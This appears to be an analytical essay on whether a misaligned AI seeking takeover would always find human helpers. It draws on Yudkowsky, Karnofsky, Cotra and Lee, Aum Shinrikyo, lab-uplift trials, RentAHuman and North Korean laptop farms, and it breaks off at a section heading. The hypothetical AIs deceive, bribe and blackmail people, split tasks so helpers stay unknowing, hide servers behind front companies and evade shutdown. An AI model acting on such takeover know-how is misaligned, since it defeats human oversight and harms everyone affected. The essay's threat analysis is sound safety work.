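# The argument that some people will always help a misaligned AI

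## What the argument says and where it comes from

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI trying to take control of the world would always find people to help it, because among billions of people some would do so for money, out of conviction or because the AI had deceived them. If this argument is right, human refusal would not reliably stop such an AI.

The argument concerns a *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The feared outcome is a *takeover*, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains control that humans cannot reverse. Software has no body or legal identity, so many accounts of takeover include people who do things for the AI that require one. A *helper* is any person whose actions advance the AI's plan, whatever that person knows or intends. Helpers include a clerk who forwards a parcel in good faith and an engineer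 who hands over passwords because he wants the AI to take over.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeover plan needs some human help, at least in its early stages.
2. The AI can reach billions of people.
3. Some of the people it asks will agree.
4. A few who agree are enough.

From these it follows that the AI will get the help it needs, however many people turn it down.

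Refusal stops the AI's plan only if everyone it asks refuses. Suppose that 999 people in 1,000 would refuse a certain request. An AI that asked 10,000 people could still expect about ten to agree. The probability that a person the AI approaches agrees to help is the *willing share*, or p, which is 0.001 here. A plan has a *disjunctive requirement* when any one of many people could provide the help it needs, and even a tiny p may be enough to meet that requirement.

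If a plan needs particular people to agree, however, each additional person it requires lowers the chance of success. If two named guards must both open a door, and each would agree with a probability of 0.001 independently of the other, the chance that both agree is one in a million. Asking another 10,000 strangers doesn't improve that chance. A step that succeeds only if several particular people all agree is a *conjunctive requirement*. It typically involves a *positioned person*, someone whose job or access lets them do what few others can, such as a system administrator or a guard. The four premises don't specify which kind of requirement a real plan contains, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over this question.

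The need for human help may also change with time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the prospect of "self-sufficient AI": AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that together need no physical or mental work from people. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is nearly imminent. Lee, of the publication Understanding AI, thinks it may never happen. If Cotra is right, refusing to help can protect people only for a short while, because a self-sufficient AI can act without their consent. If Lee is right, it is harder to maintain that a few people are enough, because an AI that depends on human labour indefinitely has to keep power stations and chip plants staffed after it has taken control, and a few accomplices cannot do that.

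The word "agree" in the third premise is ambiguous, because a person can agree to a task without agreeing to a takeover. A *knowing helper* understands that they are assisting an AI against other people's interests. An *unknowing helper* does not know the purpose of the task, or does not know that an AI set it. An AI can replace knowing helpers with unknowing ones by dividing the plan so that each participant knows only their own part, a practice known as *compartmentation*. The willing share therefore depends on the request. It will be high for a paid errand that looks innocent and presumably much lower for an open request to help overthrow human government, so an estimate for one cannot be used for the other.

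The premises also leave out the fact that people report suspicious offers. The *effective report rate*, or r, is the probability that a person the AI approaches reports the offer and that somebody acts on the report. Reporting reverses the advantage the AI gets from approaching many people. A thousand quiet refusals may do it little harm, but a single report to someone who acts on it could end the plan, and each further approach gives another person the chance to make one.

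Several versions of the argument include blackmail, and a person under threat may obey an AI they wholly oppose. The discussion below covers help that people give voluntarily or because they are deceived, so plans that rely on coercion need a separate assessment.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that there will always be someone willing to help may mean quite different things by it.

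The weak form of the argument is that someone would help a misaligned AI. This is hard to deny, particularly if unknowing helpers count. The Spectator describes an elderly man from New Jersey whom a chatbot named Big Sis Billie persuaded to set off for New York City to meet it. He fell in the dark while rushing for his train and died after three days in intensive care. The case shows that a conversation with a machine can get a person to act in the physical world. It doesn't show more than that, because the man had no special access and the chatbot didn't ask him to do anything that would have harmed anyone else.

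The middle form holds that an AI could find and use enough helpers before someone stopped it. The existence of willing people does little to establish this. It also depends on how many helpers the plan requires, what they must be able to do, what share of people would agree to those tasks, how much work it takes to direct them, and how likely those who don't agree are to raise the alarm. The answer can differ between scenarios. For example, an AI that needs someone to rent a storage unit is in a different position from one that needs help from the night shift at a particular data centre.

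The strong form holds that refusal adds nothing to safety, which does not follow from the middle form. If one person in 100 is willing to help, an AI has to approach about 100 people for each helper it gains. If only one in 100,000 is willing, it has to approach about 100,000, which takes longer and gives far more people a chance to report it. The strong form is true only if the extra time and exposure make no difference to the AI's chance of success. That might be so for an AI that did not need people, or one that could approach any number of them without using time or resources or taking any risk. Otherwise, refusal can still improve safety even if it cannot be relied on to stop the AI.

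The claim that refusal is not a *reliable* barrier fits the middle form. Loose discussions of the argument often start with the weak form, which is easy to accept, and end with the strong form.

### One accomplice, 2008

A well-known early statement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, responds to the objection that a mind inside a computer can act only as fast as the human hands that carry out its orders. Yudkowsky supposes a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands far too slow and would look for the shortest path to fast tools of its own. He sketches one path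 it might find.

In that sketch, the AI designs molecules that assemble into microscopic machines, and commercial laboratories make the molecules to order. The AI then needs someone to handle the deliveries, who could be anyone on the internet who "can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" (as later reproduced in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*). The machines then build better machines, and Yudkowsky imagines the whole sequence taking about a week.

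Almost anyone with a postal address could carry out the human step in this plan, without needing to understand what they are doing, so it is easy to believe that an AI could find someone. The other steps are much more demanding, and all of them have to work. The design has to be right, the laboratories have to accept the orders, and the first crude machines have to function well enough to build their successors. Yudkowsky warns in the same chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable, although people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. The plan supports the premise that a few helpers are enough, but only for an AI that can do nearly everything else unaided.

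### Front companies and followers

In 2014, MIRI asked for alternatives on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. Its post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, called Yudkowsky's sketch a "classic story" and asked what an AI might do if it could not use the molecular route. MIRI wanted ways for an AI to get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within the next 15 years.

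Many of the replies gave people a larger role. One reader pictured an AI that adopts thousands of identities, earns money from blogs and freelance work, and invests in existing projects by email and telephone, so the people running them believe they have found a generous backer. Another imagined an AI that gives everyone excellent advice until the organisations that follow the advice outgrow those that don't. A third suggested that an AI might run a very successful business. Elsewhere on the forum, readers imagined the AI posing as a company to some people and as a secret society or religious group to others, paying bribes from stolen funds, and relying on a few convinced followers to register firms and buy property in its name.

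These plans depend less on technology than the 2008 sketch and more on people. Their helpers have to keep working for months or years, and some of them will grow curious. One sceptic on the forum objected that building a large company takes years of dealing with real people, and doubted that an AI's creators would notice nothing in all that time. Another, replying to the *Request*, asked whether an AI at the head of a corporation would control it or merely have the freedom that the role allows. This reader said that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but cannot hire scientists and tell them to start mass-producing nerve gas.

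This last point matters for the middle form because employees follow instructions only within limits that come with the job. An AI could try to stay inside those limits through compartmentation, giving each employee only tasks that look normal. Whether a takeover can be broken into such tasks depends on the plan, not on how many obliging people there are.

Some readers thought the AI could simply wait. Since it does not age, it might wait 50 years for the right technology and avoid every risky step until then. Waiting makes each approach safer for the AI, but it also gives people more time to discover what is going on, and it depends on nobody replacing or retraining the system in the meantime.

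### Recruitment by human-level AI, 2022

All the versions so far depend to some degree on the AI being much cleverer than any person. By 2022 there was also a version that doesn't need this assumption and relies on numbers instead.

Suppose that training the first AI with human-level abilities takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies at once for a year. That is one copy for every 17 of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. The inputs are rough estimates and could be far off, but the second premise requires far fewer copies. An AI population a thousandth of the size could still hold long, personal conversations with an enormous number of people.

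In this version, the AIs are vulnerable at the start because humans could find their servers and switch them off, so they need places to operate undisturbed. They recruit human allies through manipulation, deception and threats. They also make sincere offers, telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat those who helped them better than the rest. The allies rent servers and hold property. Since everything officially belongs to a human, the authorities have little reason to look closely, and from outside the operation might look like an investment firm that uses a lot of computers.

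The sincere offer introduces a helper who understands the bargain and accepts it, whereas the 2008 accomplice could remain ignorant throughout. The allies also now contribute a legal identity that the AI can keep using, rather than an errand.

In this version, human allies are one option among several. The AIs might also exploit security holes in the servers of the companies that run them and hide their real activity there, or use robots and weapons that humans had already put under their control. Human help would make a takeover easier but wouldn't be necessary. This weakens the first premise, and it means the AIs could still try the other routes even if every human refused to help them.

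One objection is that people would probably unite against the AIs as soon as they saw warning signs, because a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas in a civil war each side has something to gain. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could recruit openly and on a large scale. The objection is much weaker when the helpers think they work for an investment firm, because they don't see a takeover to unite against. It also doesn't apply to the few people who would welcome a takeover, whom the argument relies on.

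### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Chapter 6, titled "We'd Lose" in the online *Resources for Chapter 6*, covers how an AI confined to a computer could threaten people.

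According to The Spectator, the book grants that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them. The magazine finds hope in this, arguing that a machine that has to trick, bribe, frighten or seduce people is showing its weakness, and that people could still pull the plug. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would have many other ways to escape confinement.

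Their reply supports the argument about helpers less than it may appear to. If the AI can escape by other means, human refusal may not prevent a takeover, but that would be because of the AI's technical ability, not the supply of willing people. The magazine's inference also has a gap, because dependence on people is a weakness only if somebody notices it in time, and people who don't know they are helping an AI have no reason to shut it down. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

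### The missing number

These statements, which date from 2008 to 2025, treat it as obvious that some people would be willing to help, without arguing for it. They also tend to assume that people who understood the AI's aims would oppose them, so the AI would have to pay or trick its helpers. More recently, some writers have questioned that assumption. Some people believe it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, a view known as *successionism*, and others may become so attached to a particular AI that they side with it whatever it wants. Both groups could help knowingly, without being paid or deceived.

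Those who raise this possibility concede that existing research cannot quantify it. They suggest, among other things, studying companion chatbots, whose operators hold the conversations of millions of users, to learn how strong such attachments become over long periods. Evidence that users feel affection for a chatbot would not establish p, the probability that a person does something when asked, because many devoted users might refuse the first request that could hurt someone else.

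## How many helpers a takeover plan needs, and with what skills

Whether an AI can find enough helpers depends on what its plan requires of them, so anyone judging a takeover scenario should work out how many helpers it needs, and with what skills, before asking why people might join.

### Five questions

1. How many people does the plan need?
2. What must they be able to do?
3. What position must they hold?
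4. How much must they know?
5. How long must they go on helping?

The number of helpers should include replacements, because people fall ill, resign and lose interest. Skill and position often belong to different people. A retired engineer, for example, may know how to run a substation but not have the keys to one. Position largely decides whether a requirement is disjunctive or conjunctive. Whether unknowing helpers are an option depends on what the task requires them to know. A driver can deliver a crate without knowing what is in it, but a guard with orders to ignore an alarm will want a reason. The length of the task also matters, because a helper can finish an errand before thinking about it but has months to think about a job.

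The number of helpers a takeover plan needs, and the skills they must have, can change from one stage to the next. A plan may start with a single errand and need a workforce six months later, so an assessor who looks only at the first stage will underestimate how many people it needs.

Three cases mark out the range.

| | Case A: one errand | Case B: a hidden site | Case C: after an open break |
|---|---|---|---|
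| Number | One | About 30 at any time | Perhaps tens of millions today |
| Skill | None, if the AI has made the task simple enough | Electrical work, cooling, server repair, accounts, security | Hundreds of trades, some of them very rare |
| Position | A postal address | One legal owner; the rest come from the ordinary labour market | Particular workplaces all over the world |
| Knowledge | None | Little, for most of the staff | Everyone knows that an AI has turned on humanity |
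| Duration | A day or so | Two years | Until robots can do the work |

### One errand, or thirty jobs

In his June 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky returned to his scenario in which an AI needs only one human helper. The helper still "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently intelligent system could do at least this much.

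One person is enough only because the AI does everything else without a mistake. If its design fails the first time, or doesn't survive clumsy handling by an untrained person, someone skilled must find out what went wrong and try again, which takes longer than a day.

Case B builds on the 2022 version of the argument, in which human allies hold property for the AIs. Holden Karnofsky, who made it on the blog Cold Takes, calls such a property an "AI headquarters" but doesn't say how many people would work there. Suppose it needs thirty people and has to stay hidden for two years.

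Thirty people is a modest staff for a building that never closes. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Four such posts would take twenty people, leaving ten for purchasing, accounts and daytime repairs. If a fifth of the staff left each year and were replaced, twelve new people would join over two years, so 42 people in total would have worked there.

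Most of these jobs could go to anyone with the right skills, such as any competent electrician, but the site has to fill all of them at once. The owner is harder to replace because that person must satisfy banks and officials. The owner can also sell the building or let the police in.

Karnofsky mentions ways an AI could manage with fewer people. It could sign contracts digitally, pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, and rent server time without anyone turning up in person. The technicians would then work for the hosting company, which would be helping without knowing it. But the company could switch the servers off, which the headquarters was meant to prevent.

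The headquarters in his account also grows, as the AIs go on to build factories, robots and military equipment there. Thirty people could not staff that. Case B covers only the quiet stage in which the AI has somewhere safe to run, so the later stages need a separate estimate of the number of helpers.

### Money, members and scientists

Both cases assume that a willing person can do the job. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to bring about the end of the world, is a reason to check this assumption. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons, and its senior members included a doctor and a man with doctoral training in virology.

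Aum Shinrikyo's results were poor for a group with these advantages. Its successful attacks, with nerve gas in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Its biological programme made repeated attempts from 1990 onwards but seems not to have harmed anyone, and other projects, such as a search for uranium in Australia, came to nothing. The biological programme failed despite money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and from this Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed.

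Much of what we know about the reasons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group. The head of the biological work had studied viruses, but the project needed someone with practical experience of bacteria. Danzig contrasted this with the chemical programme, where suitably trained people could follow known procedures. Senior members also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the leader, Shoko Asahara, so he had a false picture of what his people could do.

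An AI recruiting specialists could mistake a degree for competence, as Aum did with its virologist. It could also be misled by the same kind of flattery, unless it could check the work itself.

Aum also shows how few members of a committed group may do its most harmful work. Bleek says that roughly a dozen people from the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. A dozen out of 10,000 is about one in 800, but more might have agreed to take part, since Asahara relied on people he already trusted and may never have asked the rest.

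Case B has an even closer parallel in late 1990, when police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police didn't know that Aum was building weapons facilities on that land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its facilities, and didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. A hidden site that depends on human owners can close because of legal trouble unrelated to its purpose.

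How far this applies to an AI depends on why Aum failed. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS project, thinks that bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. A capable AI in charge might prevent much of this bungling, because it would plan better than Asahara and could tell a helper what to do at each step.

### Do instructions make novices competent?

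Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to this. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off. The participants received training only in safety and, before the random split, in how to use AI.

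The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together model a demanding procedure in virology. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task (68.8% against 55.3%), though this gap just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

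So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 AI on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

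The low success rate in both groups matters more to the argument about helpers than the gap between them. The participants were willing volunteers who were paid and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but only nine of the 153, or about one in 17, completed the core tasks. For work of this kind, an AI that counted everyone who agreed to help would overestimate its usable helpers seventeenfold, and each person who failed would still have seen the project. The helpers would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial left out. These difficulties don't apply to a helper who only has to forward a parcel or sign a lease.

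The result surprised specialists, who had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), cautions that the trial tested only whether a novice working alone can do laboratory tasks with AI. The trial may also understate what AI can do in practice, because many participants were slow to learn to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

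### Better instructions and hired experts

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and there is evidence that their successors give better advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials at the computer. At the bench, only 29 of them used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41% of the people who had a sound plan, compared with 21% of the original 56.

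On this reading, bad advice caused some of the failures that people had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that new trials could show a larger benefit. Even so, at least 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed, so the hands-on work was hard too.

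Other evidence suggests that AI helps most with the work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The AI alone often did better still. In September 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google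 DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench.

In a takeover, unlike in any of these tests, the AI would take the lead. The novices in the trial had to know what to ask. An AI with its own plan could watch through a camera and point out mistakes, so the helper would only need to follow directions. That should narrow the gap between being willing to help and being able to, although none of these studies measured by how much.

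The AI might also buy the work instead of training anyone. A commercial laboratory already has competent staff, and they don't need to share the customer's aims or even know them. Some evidence suggests that this division of labour works. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Of these, 211 were selected and sent to a laboratory for testing, and 17 bound their targets as intended.

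This was an open project by a well-known company, so it is little evidence of whether a stranger with an odd order would get the same service. The success rate is also a problem for case A, because about 8% of the selected designs worked. That is useful to a customer who can order another round, but not to an AI whose single helper gets one attempt. A more capable AI would presumably do better.

Buying from legitimate firms also risks detection. Bleek thinks Aum avoided established suppliers of biological material because a purchase could be traced back to the group. An AI that hires specialists gets competent helpers, but they are better able than novices to recognise a strange request, and their firms keep records.

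### How long AI will need workers

In Case C, an AI has openly broken with humanity but still runs on human infrastructure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people operate the power plants. People also make the spare parts. The specialised chips last about five to seven years. An AI with enough chips in storage could go years without new ones, but it would need electricity constantly.

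Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed when the two discussed it in the magazine *Asterisk*. Nobody has counted properly, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number over time.

A small willing share of humanity may not be enough in case C, even though tens of millions of workers is less than 1% of all people, because the AI can't draw them from anywhere it likes. Lee says that if a mine in Chile supplies something the AI needs, somebody has to be at that mine to do the job. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Case C therefore depends on the share of existing workers who stay in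 their jobs, and some workplaces may need most of them to stay.

Unknowing help is also hard to get once an AI has openly turned against people, but people can still help it without wanting to. An engineer who keeps a power station running for a nearby hospital may also be keeping a data centre running. To refuse, people would have to cut off the machines without cutting themselves off, which is easier when the data centre has a separate power line than when it is on a shared grid.

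Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI might be able to survive and grow without any humans within five years, and more likely than not would be able to within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

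Lee's reasons come mostly from reporting on machines that already worked. Six years before the discussion, he saw small delivery robots bringing students their lunch and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots have much further to go, because they break down too often and their hands are far less sensitive than human ones. Even with a good prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines. He expects firms in the meantime to build specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a job and to pay a person for the rest.

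Cotra thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and if AI learned to control them well, they would only need to build more. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because chips are in such demand. An AI that learns quickly could pick up the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility that a very intelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves, much as in case A. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

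Once AI could do all the thinking, how long it still needed human workers would depend heavily on how fast robots could be built. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If the number of robots grew at the same rate, 10,000 would become ten million in about ten years, and a million would become ten million in a little over three. An AI that broke with humanity early would have to keep human workers through most of that growth. Binder's rate also assumes an economy that no longer needs people, so it can't be used to estimate when that need would end.

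That point may come before robots work well. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the moment when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people. No major sector has reached it. If every farm worker disappeared, for example, the tractors would stand still. If an AI had reached adequacy in making chips, power and robots, its output might fall disastrously without human workers, but it could keep operating.

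Well before then, the number of people an AI needs could fall enough to change the argument. Cotra says that if it drops to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. She suggests an intermediate stage in which the economy is mostly automated and a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee agrees that human bodies under AI direction could run a society a decade or more before robots could, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them because the jobs are so varied and widely scattered. He also doubts that people would put up with it.

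An AI could avoid the staffing problem of case C by taking over without anyone noticing, so people keep working for what they believe are their usual employers. It could also delay the break until robots do most of the work. Either way, it would have to stay hidden much longer than the two years in case B.

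## People who would help for money

An AI that keeps its plans hidden can pay people for the work it needs. The errand in case A and most of the jobs in case B only require someone who will take money from an employer they never see. Many honest people already do this through freelance websites. The argument depends on how far they, or other people, will go once the work becomes dubious or plainly criminal.

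### A website where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for jobs in the physical world. The agents can search for people by location and hourly rate. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* reported that 70,000 people signed up within days, although only about 70 agents had connected.

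For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job postings that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone opening the website. One such job was to meet a particular person at a door in Barcelona, at an exact time, with a cold soft drink. Others paid people to phone a public library, ask its opening hours and enter the answer at a web address where a program would collect it.

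The two researchers read all the postings separately, compared their judgements and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Type of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts in bulk for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
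| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The study's summary gives a median price of $25 per worker for abusive work, but that figure covers all the postings except two joke offers of about a million dollars. Most kinds of abusive work paid less. The classes of abuse add up to 35 postings, but a later part of the study gives a total of 51, so the abusive share was between 12 and 17%.

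Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications from workers, though their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. The typical posting received 29 applications. Several abusive postings received many more, including 79 for the job involving login codes and 87 for one that involved creating accounts.

The last of these postings nearly measures the willing share, p. It had 841 views, so about one view in ten led to an application. The rate for all postings was between 5 and 9%, depending on which total is right. This suggests that few people were deterred because the job was dubious. But the estimate is for a petty fraud, among people who had come to the site looking for work, and one person can view a posting several times.

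By either of the study's estimates, very few of the people who applied for these jobs were hired. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places, because a single posting can ask for hundreds of workers. According to the study, 295 of the postings were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, since 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Elsewhere the researchers treat the same 295 as a number of places, which would mean that employers had filled about 2.4% of them. One of their tables gives 0.8%.

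Some people may have done the work without being hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings the site listed as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. The study is therefore good evidence that people will apply for shady work from a stranger, but only weak evidence of how many would finish it.

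It is also weak evidence about AI employers. A programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, because a person can write a script that posts jobs. The researchers found signs of automation, such as one account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, but somebody may have told the software what to post. They found clear evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents doing things their users had not approved. Abusive job offers are also older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse.

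### What happened to the site afterwards

The supply of workers kept growing. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that by March more than 590,000 people were competing for about 11,300 openings, and a co-founder said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed tasks.

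A RentAHuman profile is a poor measure of willingness, since making one is free. At launch, only 13% of users had connected the digital wallet they needed to receive payment, according to one estimate quoted by Gizmodo. Serious users could still earn nothing. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a reporter's failure to make any money on the site.

Demand was much lower. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that employers had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that asked someone to do a task, 72 carried a label linking the employer to an agent or bot, and these were posted under only 20 names. Three quarters of those 72 listings required physical action, compared with 45% of the listings with a human label. Two rival sites had almost no jobs. The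 listings don't show who did the work or who got paid, so the company's own claim is still the only source for the number of completed jobs.

Some of the later work is ordinary. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company has used the platform to collect data for robotics firms and to help an AI manage a laundromat. An AI with bad intentions could offer the same kinds of jobs, and its workers would have no reason to turn them down.

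### Laptops for North Korea

The best evidence about paid help that lasted years and broke the law comes from cases where the employers were human. North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad to take remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. The companies send each new employee a laptop, so the workers need someone in the United States to receive it, switch it on and install software that lets them use it from overseas. They are in a similar position to the AIs in Karnofsky's version of the argument, which can do skilled work but need a human with a legal identity and an address.

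Christina Chapman of Arizona ran one of the largest of these operations. According to PC Gamer, somebody approached her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to "be the US face" of an overseas company. Her lawyers said that she was looking after her sick mother and that the work made her financially stable for the first time in her life.

The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. The overseas workers got jobs at 309 American companies and earned about $17.1 million. Chapman charged them $176,850, or about $59,000 a year. Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* that she had so much work that she hired two assistants. The scheme ended when federal agents searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops,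 and a judge later sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

How much Chapman understood is disputed. She told the FBI that she didn't know North Korea was involved, and her lawyers said she didn't fully grasp that the work was illegal. But *North Korean hackers ran US-based “laptop farm” from Arizona woman’s home* quotes a message in which she asked not to fill in certain forms herself because "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents". She seems to have known that she was helping with a fraud, whether or not she knew North Korea was behind it.

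Other hosts did similar work on a smaller scale, often for much less money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two of them, and its *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three more. An earlier announcement, *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*, describes what most of them knew.

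| Host | Pay | Period | What the host knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erick Prince | $89,000 | June 2020 to August 2024 | The workers were abroad and used false or stolen identities | 18 months in prison |
| Alexander Travis | At least $51,397 | September 2019 to November 2022 | The workers were abroad | 12 months in prison |
| Matthew Knoot | $15,100 | July 2022 to August 2023 | The laptops came addressed to another man | 18 months in prison |
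| Jason Salazar | At least $4,500 | September 2019 to November 2022 | The workers were abroad | Forfeiture of $409,876 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | At least $3,450 | September 2019 to November 2022 | The workers were abroad | Forfeiture of $681,926 |

Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay let the workers use their names, and Travis and Salazar also took drug tests for them. Overseas workers had contacted all three, so the recruiting was also remote.

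Chapman's house ran for three years and Prince's operation for about four. Both lasted longer than the two years that the hidden site in case B needs, which gives the argument some support. But these were private homes with a few people and a stack of laptops. A site with thirty staff uses far more electricity and has many more people who might talk.

The cases don't give a value for p, because the court documents don't mention people who turned the workers down. But they do show that an employer who can ask anyone in a large country will find enough hosts for a job that requires only an address and some patience. In every case the host was caught, so undiscovered operations may have lasted longer.

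### Arson over Telegram

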